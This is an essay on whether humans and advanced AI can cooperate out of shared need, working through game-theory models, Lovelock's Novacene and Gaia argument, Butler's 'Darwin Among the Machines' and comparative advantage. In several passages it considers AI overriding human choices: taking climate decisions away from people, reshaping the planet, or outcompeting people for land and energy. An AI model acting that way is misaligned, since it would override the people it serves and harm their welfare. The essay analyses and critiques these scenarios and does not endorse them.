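# Can humans and AI cooperate because both need a stable planet? The case for mutual benefit and the case against it

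## What a shared interest is and when it leads to cooperation

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humans and highly capable machines can live in peace because each has a use for what the other protects or supplies. The British scientist James Lovelock, for example, argued that people and machines both need a cool planet, so both have reason to keep it cool. Critics answer that machines may do well in conditions that would harm people, or may keep the planet stable without human help. Some add that machines may one day need nothing from people. The argument depends on a link between what two parties need and how they will treat each other, which economists and philosophers have long studied, mostly among humans.

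Hot summers already harm people and computers together on a small scale. In June 2026, several chillers failed at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England. Temperatures rose in the operating theatres and the hospital's digital infrastructure, and Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) postponed some planned procedures. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* (2026) reports that hospitals in England and Wales cancelled at least 1,110 operations because of heat over 17 days that May and June, based on figures from only 59 of the 140 hospital bodies asked. When London reached 40°C on 19 July 2022, both data centres of a large hospital trust failed on the same day, although each was the other's backup. The trust's review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), records that most clinical IT systems went down, staff switched to paper, and recovery took weeks.

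Suppose a company owns the data centre and a city government is responsible for the people around it. Extreme heat threatens both the data centre and the people. Do the company and the city have reason to work together?

A heatwave gives a data-centre company and the city around it a shared interest in a working grid, but it also makes them compete for the grid's power. During a heatwave in May 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced in *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) that PJM, the country's largest grid operator, could call on data centres' backup generators to help prevent blackouts. By July, PJM also had emergency authority to temporarily reduce some data centres' power use, Betz reported in *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (2026). Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's environmental effects at the University of California,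 Riverside, called a heatwave "almost the worst situation for data center operation" in ABC News' *Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers* (2026). Operators can cool their servers by refrigeration, which uses a lot of electricity, or by evaporation, which uses a lot of water, and the diesel generators that protect them against outages pollute the air nearby.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

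People who say that humans and AI "need each other" may mean any of four things:

- Both parties want the same outcome, each for its own reasons. This is a shared interest.
- Each party would lose something it needs if the other were gone. This is mutual dependence.
- Both parties gain from exchange. A relationship that leaves both better off than they would be without each other is a mutualism, a term from biology.
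- One party cares about the other's welfare for its own sake. Where an AI cares in this way about human welfare, the usual word is alignment.

Two parties can share an interest without depending on each other. Suppose a hospital and a data centre are on the same grid and have no other dealings. The managers of both want the grid to keep working, but if the data centre closed, the hospital would lose nothing and more electricity would be available. The hospital would depend on the data centre if it kept its patient records there. Doctors at Guy's and St Thomas' depended on their machines in this way, and when the machines failed, the doctors could not open the records of patients they were treating.

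Exchange requires neither dependence nor affection. A hospital may rent computing from a company because renting is cheaper than buying, even though it could manage without renting. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) quotes David Hume on learning to do another person a service "without bearing him any real kindness", in the expectation of a service in return. Care can also exist without exchange, as when someone gives money to strangers who will never repay it.

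Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. Computers overheat, which gives some support to the claim that humans and AI share an interest in a cool climate but has no bearing on whether machines need people or would care about them.

### What it means for an AI to have an interest

Something can have a physical need without having an interest. A car needs oil but does nothing to get it. To say that an AI has interests, we have to suppose that it acts towards some outcomes and away from others, but we don't have to assume that it has feelings. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the preferences of AI systems as a summary of what they reliably do. This approach has two older sources. The economist Paul Samuelson inferred preferences from choices, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in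 which an observer predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a spectator can correctly predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to keep its queen, without deciding whether it feels anything. In the same sense, an AI has an interest in a cool climate if it reliably acts to bring about outcomes that heat would prevent.

Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, doubts that today's systems are partners in cooperation, because they bear no liability and have no stake in what follows from their output. Codreanu cites *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court case in which a lawyer relied on material that a language model had made up, and only the lawyer bore the consequences. With such systems, the actual partner is the company that builds or deploys them, and Mohseni takes a similar view of any AI that remains a tool.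 But liability is only one way of having something to lose. Mohseni's argument requires that AI systems act as if they pursued goals and that those goals can differ from what their developers intended, and researchers have observed both.

An AI's interest in the climate would probably be instrumental. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal, whatever that goal is. A system that designs drugs and a system that trades shares both need working computers, so both have an instrumental reason to keep heat from wrecking them. The same reasoning has a less comfortable side, since more resources also serve almost any open-ended goal, and people are using many of those resources. Instrumental reasons lapse, too, when a cheaper means turns up. An AI whose chips tolerated great heat would lose much of its reason to keep the planet cool. Alignment does not lapse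 for that reason, because human welfare is then part of the goal. Mohseni represents alignment by a number α between 0 and 1:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × (output towards its own goal) + α × (human payoff)

When α = 0, the AI gives people only what it benefits from giving them, and when α = 1, its only goal is their welfare.

### When a shared interest is enough

Game theorists write down what each party gets from each combination of choices. Skyrms takes the stag hunt from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer together if they keep to their posts, but any of them can run off after a hare alone. The company and the city face a similar choice. They can pay jointly for a second power line, which neither can afford alone, or each can buy its own generators. With Skyrms's numbers, each party gets 4 if both pay for the line, 3 if it buys generators, whatever the other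 does, and 0 if it pays its share of the line but the other doesn't. Each cell gives the company's payoff and then the city's.

| | City pays for the line | City buys generators |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for the line | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company buys generators | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If each expects the other to pay, both do best by paying. If each expects the other to buy generators, both do best by buying generators. Both outcomes are stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that the city will pay. Paying is then worth 4*p* on average, and generators are worth a certain 3, so the company should pay only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, paying is worth only 2, so the company should buy generators. A shared interest is enough here once each side has good reason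 to trust the other. Such reasons are easier to find between two parties than among many. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a common meadow but a thousand could not. That is a bad sign for a public good such as a stable climate, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it.

Trust cannot bring about cooperation in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, researchers at the RAND Corporation devised this game in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences that gave it its name. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the company and the city can each cut their electricity use or run everything. The payoffs are again the ones Skyrms uses.

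| | City cuts its use | City runs everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company cuts its use | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company runs everything | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The city and the company both want the grid to hold, and each prefers the outcome in which both cut their power use (3 each) to the one in which neither does (2 each). But if the city cuts, the company gets 4 by running everything and 3 by cutting. If the city runs everything, the company gets 2 by running everything too and 1 by cutting. So the company does better by running everything whatever the city does, even if it is certain that the city will cut. The same is true for the city.

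*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2007) describes an easier case, "Prisoner's Delight", in which each party does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Two men sit in a boat, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. If one rests, the other will row anyway. Cooperation is then nearly automatic, but the man who rests has no leverage over the man who rows. An AI that would cool the planet whatever people did would be in the rower's position. People would benefit, but the AI would not need their help.

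Humans and AI could both want a cool planet in any of the three games. To tell which game they are playing, we would need to know what each side gives up by helping, what it gets if it leaves the work to the other, and whether it can do the work alone.

Repetition can also change the game. Suppose that after each hot afternoon there is a 60 per cent chance of another, and that each side can either run everything every time or cut until the other side fails to cut, then stop cutting for good. Two parties that both follow the conditional rule earn 3 a round for an average of 2.5 rounds, or 7.5. Against a partner who follows that rule, a party that always runs everything takes 4 at once and 2 in each later round, which comes to an average of 7, so cheating now earns less than cooperating. Two cheats still earn 5 each, however, and a lone conditional cooperator who meets a cheat earns 4, so Skyrms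 concludes that repetition has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt. Trust is still a problem, because with these numbers cooperating is the better choice only for a side that puts the chance of the other following the conditional rule above two thirds. If the chance of another round falls below 50 per cent, cheating again earns more, even against a conditional cooperator.

Caring about the other side's payoff can also lead to cooperation. Suppose an AI takes the company's place in the single hot afternoon and uses Mohseni's weighting, where α is the weight it gives the human payoff. If the city cuts, the AI values cutting at 3 and running everything at 4 − 3α, so cutting is better once α exceeds one third. The same threshold holds if the city runs everything. Above it, the AI cuts its use whatever the city does, even without trust or a future round. The one-third threshold applies only to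 this table, because any value of α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

### Better than no deal, worse than never having met

Even successful cooperation can leave one side worse off than it was at the start. Explaining this requires two points of comparison. The no-interaction baseline is how well a party would do if the other had never existed. The disagreement point is how well it does if the two fail to reach an agreement. Suppose the city was worth 10 to its residents before the data centre came. The company then outbids them for electricity, so without a deal the city is worth only 6 to them. The company would have made 7 elsewhere and makes 10 here without a deal. An agreement to share the grid sensibly would produce a combined 20 for the residents and the company.

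| | City | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The two never meet (no-interaction baseline) | 10 | 7 |
| They meet and talks fail (disagreement point) | 6 | 10 |
| They reach an agreement | 8 | 12 |

The last row follows a rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, that the parties settle where the product of their gains over the disagreement point is largest. Here each gains 2, so the product is 4. Splits of 7 and 13 or 9 and 11 would give a product of only 3. The city is right to sign, because 8 is better than 6, but it is still worse off than if the company had never come. Better haggling could not return the city to its old position, because the company will refuse anything below 10, which leaves at most 10 for the city. The calculation does not include that old position. Mohseni makes the same point about humans and AI, that an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to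 both and still leave the weaker party below its baseline. Such an agreement does not meet the definition of mutualism.

Mohseni defines the baseline differently for humans and AI. For humans, it is their situation before AI. An AI would not exist if people never had, so its baseline is what it could achieve with all the resources and no human contribution. The baseline is the relevant test because those who hope for mutual benefit expect AI to leave people better off than they were, and Mohseni does not offer it as a standard of fairness.

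Leverage, the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to make it worse off, could lift the city back above 10. Data centres depend on local resources such as water. ABC News reported that one in Lowell, Massachusetts, uses about 118,000 gallons a day at the height of summer, and that the head of the firm running it said he chose the city for its abundant water. Suppose the city in the example controls the water and can refuse it without losing anything itself, which cuts the company's payoff without a deal from 10 to 4. Nash's rule now gives the city 11 and the company 9. Both do better than they would without a deal, even though the company cares no more about the city than before. The city keeps this advantage for as long as the company cannot get its water elsewhere. Mohseni's case against lasting mutual benefit depends on the possibility that an AI could get everything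 it needs elsewhere.

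## Lovelock's argument that humans and machines both need a cool planet

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was a British chemist and inventor who spent most of his career outside universities. In 1957 he invented the electron capture detector, which finds traces of man-made chemicals in air, and he later used it to track the gases that were damaging the ozone layer. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), his last book, he applied that idea to artificial intelligence. Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who co-wrote the book, recalls in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that he spent three months shortening and ordering the manuscript, which had baffled the publisher.

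"Novacene" is Lovelock's name for an age in which new beings, descended from today's AI systems, design and copy themselves. He called them cyborgs. The word usually means a mixture of flesh and machine, but Lovelock's cyborgs have no flesh at all. He expected them to think about 10,000 times faster than people and still to live at peace with people, for these reasons:

1. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and without something to offset it the Earth would overheat.
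2. Living things have offset it so far, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. Electronic beings could not survive on an Earth much hotter than 50 °C, and neither could people.
4. Cyborgs will understand this, and will see that organic life is the cooling system already in place.
5. They will therefore protect organic life, including people, for their own sake.

Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019) reprints an extract in which Lovelock predicts that self-interest will make cyborgs "eager to maintain our species as collaborators". In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), Lovelock adds that they will need "us and the whole organic world" and concludes that "Gaia will keep the peace".

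The first and third steps describe a shared interest in a cool planet. The second and fourth make the machines depend on living things to keep it cool. Lovelock thought the dependence was mutual. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he said that people would need the cyborgs "very badly", because overheating is the greatest threat to life on Earth. He expected no help from rules that people impose on machines, so if he is right, peace doesn't require alignment, or working out how to make an AI care about people.

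Lovelock's 50 °C limit applies to the average temperature of a planet covered in water, although he granted that electronics could in theory work at up to 200 °C. The Earth's average is now about 15 °C. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock explains that a warmer sea gives off more water vapour, which traps heat and warms the sea further. He thought this process would become irreversible at an average of about 47 °C. The oceans might eventually turn into a fluid, neither liquid nor gas, that dissolves rock. A machine built to run at 80 °C would be no safer, because the Earth would keep warming past that temperature. Lovelock gave no references for either threshold, and the limit for organic life, which supposedly matches the one for machines, is uncertain too. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) puts the limit for land plants at 338 K, or 65 °C.

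### How quickly the Sun is brightening

A planet's temperature settles where the sunlight it absorbs equals the heat it gives off. Let *S* be the power of sunlight at the Earth's distance, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and let *A* be the albedo, the fraction of light that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area π*R*² but radiates heat from its whole surface, 4π*R*². Each square metre therefore absorbs *S*(1 − *A*)/4 on average, which is 238 watts. A body at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ per square metre, where σ is a constant of physics, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives:

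T = [S(1 − A)/4σ]^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

That is −18 °C. The actual average is about 33 degrees higher because greenhouse gases hold heat in.

Temperature varies with the fourth root of sunlight, so it responds weakly to changes in the Sun's brightness. If the Sun brightens by 1 per cent, *T* rises by about 0.25 per cent (1.01^(1/4) ≈ 1.0025), or about 0.6 K before any feedbacks. The same rule gives the estimate in *Solar structure and evolution* (2020) that a 30 per cent change in the Sun's output would shift the Earth's temperature by around 20 K.

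The Sun brightens because fusion in its core turns four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus. With fewer particles to hold it up, the core contracts and heats, and fusion speeds up. (Lovelock said that helium acts as a greenhouse gas inside the Sun, which is not the standard explanation.) *Some glimpses from helioseismology at the dynamics of the deep solar interior* (2015) gives an approximate formula, due to the astrophysicist Douglas Gough, for the Sun's output *L* at age *t*, compared with its output today, *L*☉, at its present age *t*☉:

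L(t) = L☉ / [1 + 0.4(1 − t/t☉)]

At *t* = 0 the formula gives 71 per cent of today's output. At present it gives a rise of just under 9 per cent per billion years, which matches the rate of 0.009 per cent per million years in *Magnitudes and Timescales of Total Solar Irradiance Variability* (2016). A 1 per cent increase therefore takes about 110 million years. Without feedbacks, the brightening Sun would warm the Earth by less than a millionth of a degree per century.

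Feedbacks bring the danger closer, but it is still far off. According to *Magnitudes and Timescales*, the Sun would take another 3.5 billion years to make the Earth's surface like that of Venus, though extra evaporation from the oceans could make the planet unfit for complex life in about one billion. Lovelock expected several hundred million years. Recent estimates are longer. In earlier studies, plants often died from a lack of carbon dioxide, because warmth speeds up the chemical reactions by which rocks remove it from the air. *Substantial extension* uses a weaker effect of warmth on those reactions, so plants survive until they overheat, and the land biosphere lasts nearly twice as long. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) puts the upper end at 1.86 billion years.

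### The Gaia hypothesis

Lovelock came to the Gaia hypothesis in the 1960s, when NASA wanted to know how to look for life on Mars. He proposed examining the planet's air from a distance. On a lifeless planet, gases react until few reactive ones are left, whereas the Earth's air is 21 per cent oxygen, which plants keep replacing. He reasoned that if living things make the air, they may also regulate it. He developed the idea with the biologist Lynn Margulis, and the novelist William Golding suggested naming it after the Greek goddess of the Earth.

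The Sun's history gave Lovelock a reason to think that something regulates the climate. *Setting the Stage* (2026) estimates that the Sun was 20 to 25 per cent dimmer between 4 and 2.5 billion years ago. With that dimmer Sun and today's 33 °C of greenhouse warming, the Earth's average temperature would have been between −3 and 1 °C. Yet geologists find that the early Earth was not frozen over. It probably had more greenhouse gas, which must then have declined as the Sun brightened. Lovelock credited living things with removing the gas, and pointed to chalk cliffs, in which the shells of sea creatures have locked away carbon. He also wrote that a 20 per cent rise in sunlight should have heated the surface to 50 °C. Sunlight alone would have added only about 11 °C, so the surface would have become that hot only if the early greenhouse gas had also remained.

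Scientists distinguish a weak version of the Gaia hypothesis, in which life strongly influences the climate, from a strong one, in which life regulates the climate to suit itself. Few now dispute the weak version. Lovelock's case for peace depends on a more specific claim than either, that the planet would become too hot for machines if living things were gone.

Evolutionary biologists attacked the strong version first. Natural selection improves organisms because many compete and the better ones leave more descendants, but there is only one biosphere, and it has no offspring. *Notes from the Greenhouse World* (2009) calls this the "population of one" problem and traces it to Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins. Dawkins argued that selection could have produced a self-regulating Earth only if the universe were full of dead planets that had failed to regulate themselves. According to Appleyard,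 Lovelock answered that something that has lasted four billion years does not need to reproduce.

That reply explains why Gaia might not need descendants, but it doesn't explain how regulation arose. In a London Review of Books review of Lovelock's earlier book *A Rough Ride to the Future*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that feedbacks helpful to life are accidents. A new trait that helped one species could spread even if it would doom all the others. Animals have many defences because selection built them, but one helpful feedback on Earth is no reason to expect another when a new danger comes. Earth's history also looks less stable than we would expect if the planet were well regulated. The seas may have largely frozen over more than once, and atmospheric oxygen seems to have climbed to somewhere between 27 and 35 per cent before falling to 15.

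Gaia's defenders have since proposed a kind of selection that needs only one planet. When living things wreck their surroundings, many die and the system starts again in a new arrangement. Arrangements that do less damage last. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) defends a version in which the stable periods grow longer over time. Andrew Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had worked with Lovelock, came to prefer the explanation that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed stable, so observers will find themselves on one whether or not life kept it stable.

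Rocks and volcanoes may do much of the regulating. Carbon dioxide dissolved in rain reacts with rock, the products wash into the sea, and volcanoes return the gas to the air. Warmth speeds up the removal of carbon dioxide, which cools the planet again. Plants strengthen this process, but it can run without them. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) concludes that life may not be necessary for a habitable planet, though the model does not rule out that life makes the climate more stable. The model is direct evidence against Lovelock's premise that a lifeless Earth would be far too hot to live on. Without that premise, cyborgs could want a cool planet but have no use for forests or plankton.

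### Daisyworld

Critics also suspected that a planet could regulate its temperature only if something intended it to. Watson and Lovelock answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a mathematical model of a planet on which only black and white daisies grow. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* gives the main numbers. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, white daisies 0.75 and bare ground 0.5. Daisies grow only between 5 and 40 °C, and they grow best at 22.5 °C. The growth rate at temperature *T* is:

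β(T) = 1 − [(22.5 − T)/17.5]²

Each colour of daisy spreads at a rate equal to its area × (bare ground × β − death rate), with a death rate of 0.3. The planet's albedo is the average of the three surfaces' albedos, weighted by area, and the energy balance sets the planet's temperature. Because black daisies absorb more light, a black patch is always 10 degrees warmer than a white one.

Suppose the star is faint. Black daisies warm their own patches towards 22.5 °C and spread, the planet darkens, and it warms. As the star brightens, the black patches become too hot, the white daisies gain ground, and the planet reflects more light. When both colours hold their ground, they must be growing equally fast, so their patches must be equally far from 22.5 °C. The white patches sit at 17.5 °C and the black ones at 27.5 °C, however bright the star is. Only the mixture changes. Solving the equations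 with Watson and Lovelock's values gives these results:

| Star's brightness | Bare planet | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet with daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 55% of surface | 12% of surface | 25 °C |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 27% | 40% | 22 °C |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 10% | 58% | 20 °C |

The bare planet warms by 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by 5. The daisies regulate the temperature without intending to. This regulation ends abruptly at a brightness of about 1.56, when the last white daisies die and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C.

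Daisyworld answers the objection about intention, but it is weaker evidence about the Earth because its designers chose daisies whose effect on their own patch also helps the whole planet. *Maximisation Principles* adds grey daisies with the same albedo as bare ground. The three colours cannot all coexist, and over part of the range of the star's brightness only the grey daisies survive, so the temperature follows that brightness. The model cannot settle whether real organisms resemble the black and white daisies or the grey ones, which is a question for geologists and biologists.

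### Would fast thinkers care about a slow threat?

Even if Lovelock was right about Gaia and the 50 °C limit, his argument works only if the cyborgs care about a danger at least several hundred million years away. At 10,000 times human speed, the 110 million years in which the Sun brightens by 1 per cent would feel like more than a trillion. (A day's flight to Australia would feel like 27 years, not the 3,000 that Lovelock gives.) When Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, asked whether the cyborgs could find a way to survive the Sun, Lovelock said they might not worry about a future that seemed so distant to them.

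Even a very patient cyborg might give almost no weight to a benefit 110 million years away. If it cared about each year just one millionth less than the year before, the weight would be about 10⁻⁴⁸. Lovelock could have replied that a cyborg that expected to live forever might not discount the future at all. But such a cyborg would also have 100 million years to prepare some other defence. Lovelock himself mentioned mirrors that reflect sunlight away from the Earth, and he thought such projects would be well within the cyborgs' power.

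The peace Lovelock promised is also temporary. He wrote that cyborgs will need people "initially at least" and may prefer to collaborate "for a while at least". Later they might ask why they should stay on Earth, where oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is too much water. He expected that organic Gaia would probably die eventually and that the cyborgs would not grieve for humanity. Appleyard reports that Lovelock gave the Novacene about a century, while Powell, in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports about a billion years. The Sun brightens by only about a millionth of 1 per cent in a century, so if the Novacene is that short, it will end long before the solar warming that was supposed to keep the peace makes any difference.

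Lovelock's favourite comparison, in which he expected cyborgs to see people as people see plants, is no more reassuring. He took comfort from the crowds who visit Kew Gardens, the botanical gardens in London. People depend on plants for food and oxygen, yet they have cleared forests, and their dependence protects wheat much better than it protects a rare orchid. Cyborgs that needed the organic world might likewise look after plankton and forests but have no particular reason to look after people. Lovelock did give people a role, telling BBC Science Focus that they contribute on "the intelligence level" rather than the metabolic one, but he expected cyborgs to be far more intelligent than people.

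### Can near-term warming carry the argument instead?

Warming caused by people is much faster than warming caused by the Sun, which alone would need about 350 million years to add the 2 degrees that climate scientists warn against. A threat from greenhouse gases would therefore fall within the period when Lovelock expected people and cyborgs to work together. But he thought it very unlikely that the Earth's whole surface would get anywhere near his limit of 47 °C in the imaginable future. He suggested that an average of 30 °C might tip the planet into further heating, though he admitted that nobody knows.

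Heat can harm machines well below that limit, as it did when both of a London hospital trust's data centres failed on a 40 °C day. But operators can fit better chillers or move. In *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* (The Ecologist, 2025), the environmental writer Herbert Girardet notes that cooling can take some 40 per cent of a data centre's energy, and that developers are considering sites in cold regions, on the ocean floor and even in space. Farmers and city dwellers have fewer choices. Ordinary warming therefore gives machines much less reason to cool the planet than to cool their own buildings.

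Lovelock's better near-term argument is about accidents. He compared the Earth to an old person who is well enough from day to day but might not survive a fall. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could kill much of the life that removes carbon dioxide, and if the planet were already warm, the survivors might not be able to cool it again. Daisyworld shows how that could happen. At a brightness of 1.3, the daisies hold the planet at about 19 °C, and it shows no sign of trouble. If a disaster kills them all, the bare planet warms to about 47 °C (which matches Lovelock's figure for the Earth only by coincidence), too hot for new daisies to grow.

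An accident could happen in any century, so even an impatient cyborg would have some reason to guard against it. This seems to be the strongest version of Lovelock's case, although it still relies on the disputed premise that life keeps the Earth from overheating. The Earth's past is some evidence against this case. Lovelock described an asteroid about a kilometre wide that fell into the South Pacific some 2 million years ago and left almost no sign of lasting damage to the biosphere. He argued that the planet is more fragile now, but did not estimate how much more.

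A further difficulty is that people are causing the near-term warming. Lovelock told Powell that human mistakes were heating the planet and that part of the trouble was "there's just too many of us". A cyborg that badly wanted a cool Earth would have a reason to stop people burning fossil fuels, but the shared interest doesn't determine whether it would help them build something cleaner or take the decision away from them. Today's machines don't obviously help keep the planet cool either. Girardet points to data centres' growing demand for electricity, and doubts that AI systems share a purpose with the planet at all.

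### How reviewers received *Novacene*

The science writer John Gribbin, a friend and biographer of Lovelock, recommended the book in *Literary Review* and judged it as important and accessible as anything Lovelock had written. Other reviewers liked Lovelock more than his reasoning. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whom Powell interviewed, considers Gaia central to the study of life in the universe, but said that forecasts about AI like Lovelock's rest on untested assumptions about brains and consciousness.

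Tom Chivers, who has written a book about the risks of AI, complained in UnHerd that *Novacene* has no references, so he could not tell what its claims about AI and the climate were based on. He also thought that Lovelock's cyborgs were too powerful for his argument to work. Beings that capable might strip away the atmosphere if it was inconveniently warm, or turn the whole Earth into memory banks and processors. A rise to 50 °C threatens only those who need the planet to stay roughly as it is. Chivers suspected that Lovelock still imagined AIs with human minds, which would care about the things that people care about. He thought that AIs' behavior would depend on how people build them and what people tell them to do.

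In the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*, Meehan Crist objected to the book's fatalism. She wrote that Lovelock never considers that people might cut their emissions fast enough to save their own civilisations, and that he leaves out questions of justice by treating climate change as a stage in evolution. She also questioned his step from organic life to human life, since it isn't clear that Gaia needs people to control the climate. She suggested that perhaps the cyborgs would keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humour.

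## The case that AI will go on needing people

In an older argument for peace with machines, people do the necessary work themselves, so Meehan Crist's objection to Lovelock, that the planet may need plankton without needing people, does not apply. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius". He predicted that machines would come to rule people much as people rule horses and dogs, and that they would rule kindly because "our interests are inseparable from theirs".

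Butler pointed out that people feed machines, repair them when they break down, turn the wrecks into new machines, and build each new generation. He asked his readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man had died and that nothing could come in from abroad. A great many people would die, and he thought machines would be at least as badly off if people vanished. People also relied on machines, so the dependence was mutual.

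Butler argued that machines depend on people for the survival of their kind only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He was inconsistent about whether they would. He wrote that the breeding of machines would always stay in human hands, but a few lines later he wrote that machines might breed, because people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". The second remark is more damaging to his argument because it implies that people would want to end the dependence that protects them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he described an easier way for machines to reproduce. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he compared a complicated machine to a city and asked how many machines had been made without the help of other machines. On that view, no single machine has to copy itself. A self-sufficient AI, one with enough machinery to maintain, power and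 reproduce itself if every human were gone, could be a whole network of mines, factories and robots.

Butler's comparison with farm animals is not very comforting either. He wrote, perhaps as a joke, that eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. But a farmer who lives by sheep has good reason to keep a flock and no reason to spare any particular sheep. Butler himself called for immediate war to the death on every machine instead of recommending this bargain, and added that if people could no longer manage such a war, their servitude had already begun. The urgency fits his argument, because people can win that war for good only while machines cannot replace themselves.

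### What an hour of human work is worth to an AI

Butler's machines need people for jobs that machines cannot do. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that AI may find it worthwhile to hire people even if it can do every job better. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. For example, an investor who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because the investor's time is worth more in other work.

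Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 50 meals in an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 2 meals.

| | One AI-hour | One human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 1 |
| Meals | 50 | 2 |
| Reports given up to make one meal | 2 | ½ |

The AI is better at both cooking and writing reports, but it gives up 2 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. At any price in between, both gain from trade. At 1 report per meal, the person cooks for an hour and sells the 2 meals for 2 reports, when an hour of writing would have produced only 1. The AI trades 2 reports for meals that it would have given up 4 reports to cook. But the AI will never trade more than 2 reports for a meal, so the person can earn at most 4 reports an hour.

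Trade of this kind requires a limit on the amount of AI, because an AI with unlimited hours would give up nothing by cooking. Smith thinks computing power sets the limit, since the world has only so much of it at any time and human brains use none. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment, where a human doctor would produce $200. The same amount could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. When a reader objected that computing power would become extremely cheap, Smith replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so the value lost by using it on lesser jobs would keep rising.

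How much of that reaches the worker depends on what AI gets better at. If the AI in the example becomes ten times better at both jobs, it still gives up 2 reports to make a meal, and an hour of human work still earns at most 4 reports. If it becomes ten times better at reports alone, it gives up 20 reports per meal, and an hour of human work can earn up to 40. Comparative advantage therefore implies some gain from trade, but not necessarily a good wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every task that people can.) *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

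Mohseni groups Smith's argument with two others. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that when AI complements people, they remain "indispensable for value creation" and so keep bargaining power at work and in politics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Brynjolfsson's argument no longer holds if AI learns to do the work alone. Altman's may well hold for nurses and musicians, but it only shows that people will go on needing one another. Their customers still need an income, and an AI that doesn't share this care for people has no reason to pay for their services.

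### When the worker and the computer need the same land

The example so far leaves out the cost of keeping the worker alive. Suppose that feeding the worker takes, for each hour of work, land and energy that an AI could use to produce 10 reports. The landowner can get up to 10 reports from an AI for those resources, so the worker's food costs about 10 reports per hour of work, while the worker earns at most 4. The worker therefore can't earn enough to eat, even though every trade benefits both sides.

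The land and energy a worker uses to cook 2 meals would run the AI for a tenth of an hour, long enough for it to cook 5. Once people and AI compete for a scarce input, the outcome depends on which of them makes more from it. Even if the AI becomes ten times better at reports, the worker still can't afford the land, because the ceiling on the wage rises to 40 but the land is now worth 100.

Smith described this exception himself. Only AI is limited by compute, but people and AI both need energy. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. He compared the danger to what happened to horses after motor vehicles arrived. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land under their stables and the time people spent caring for them had become more valuable in other uses. He also pointed to India in the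 late 1800s, where historians think growing crops for distant buyers worsened a famine that killed millions.

Smith had two reasons to doubt that AI would do the same to people. The first was that energy is far from the only limit on compute. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little. If AI is short of chips, taking over farmland won't help it produce more reports, so it gives up almost nothing by leaving the worker's food alone. The second was that governments would not let people starve and could tax the owners of AI or ration its energy. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that readers could take it as a case for some legal limit on data centres. The point about chips holds for as long as the shortage lasts. The point about governments is sensible too, but it relies on people's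 power over AI and its owners rather than on any need that AI has for people.

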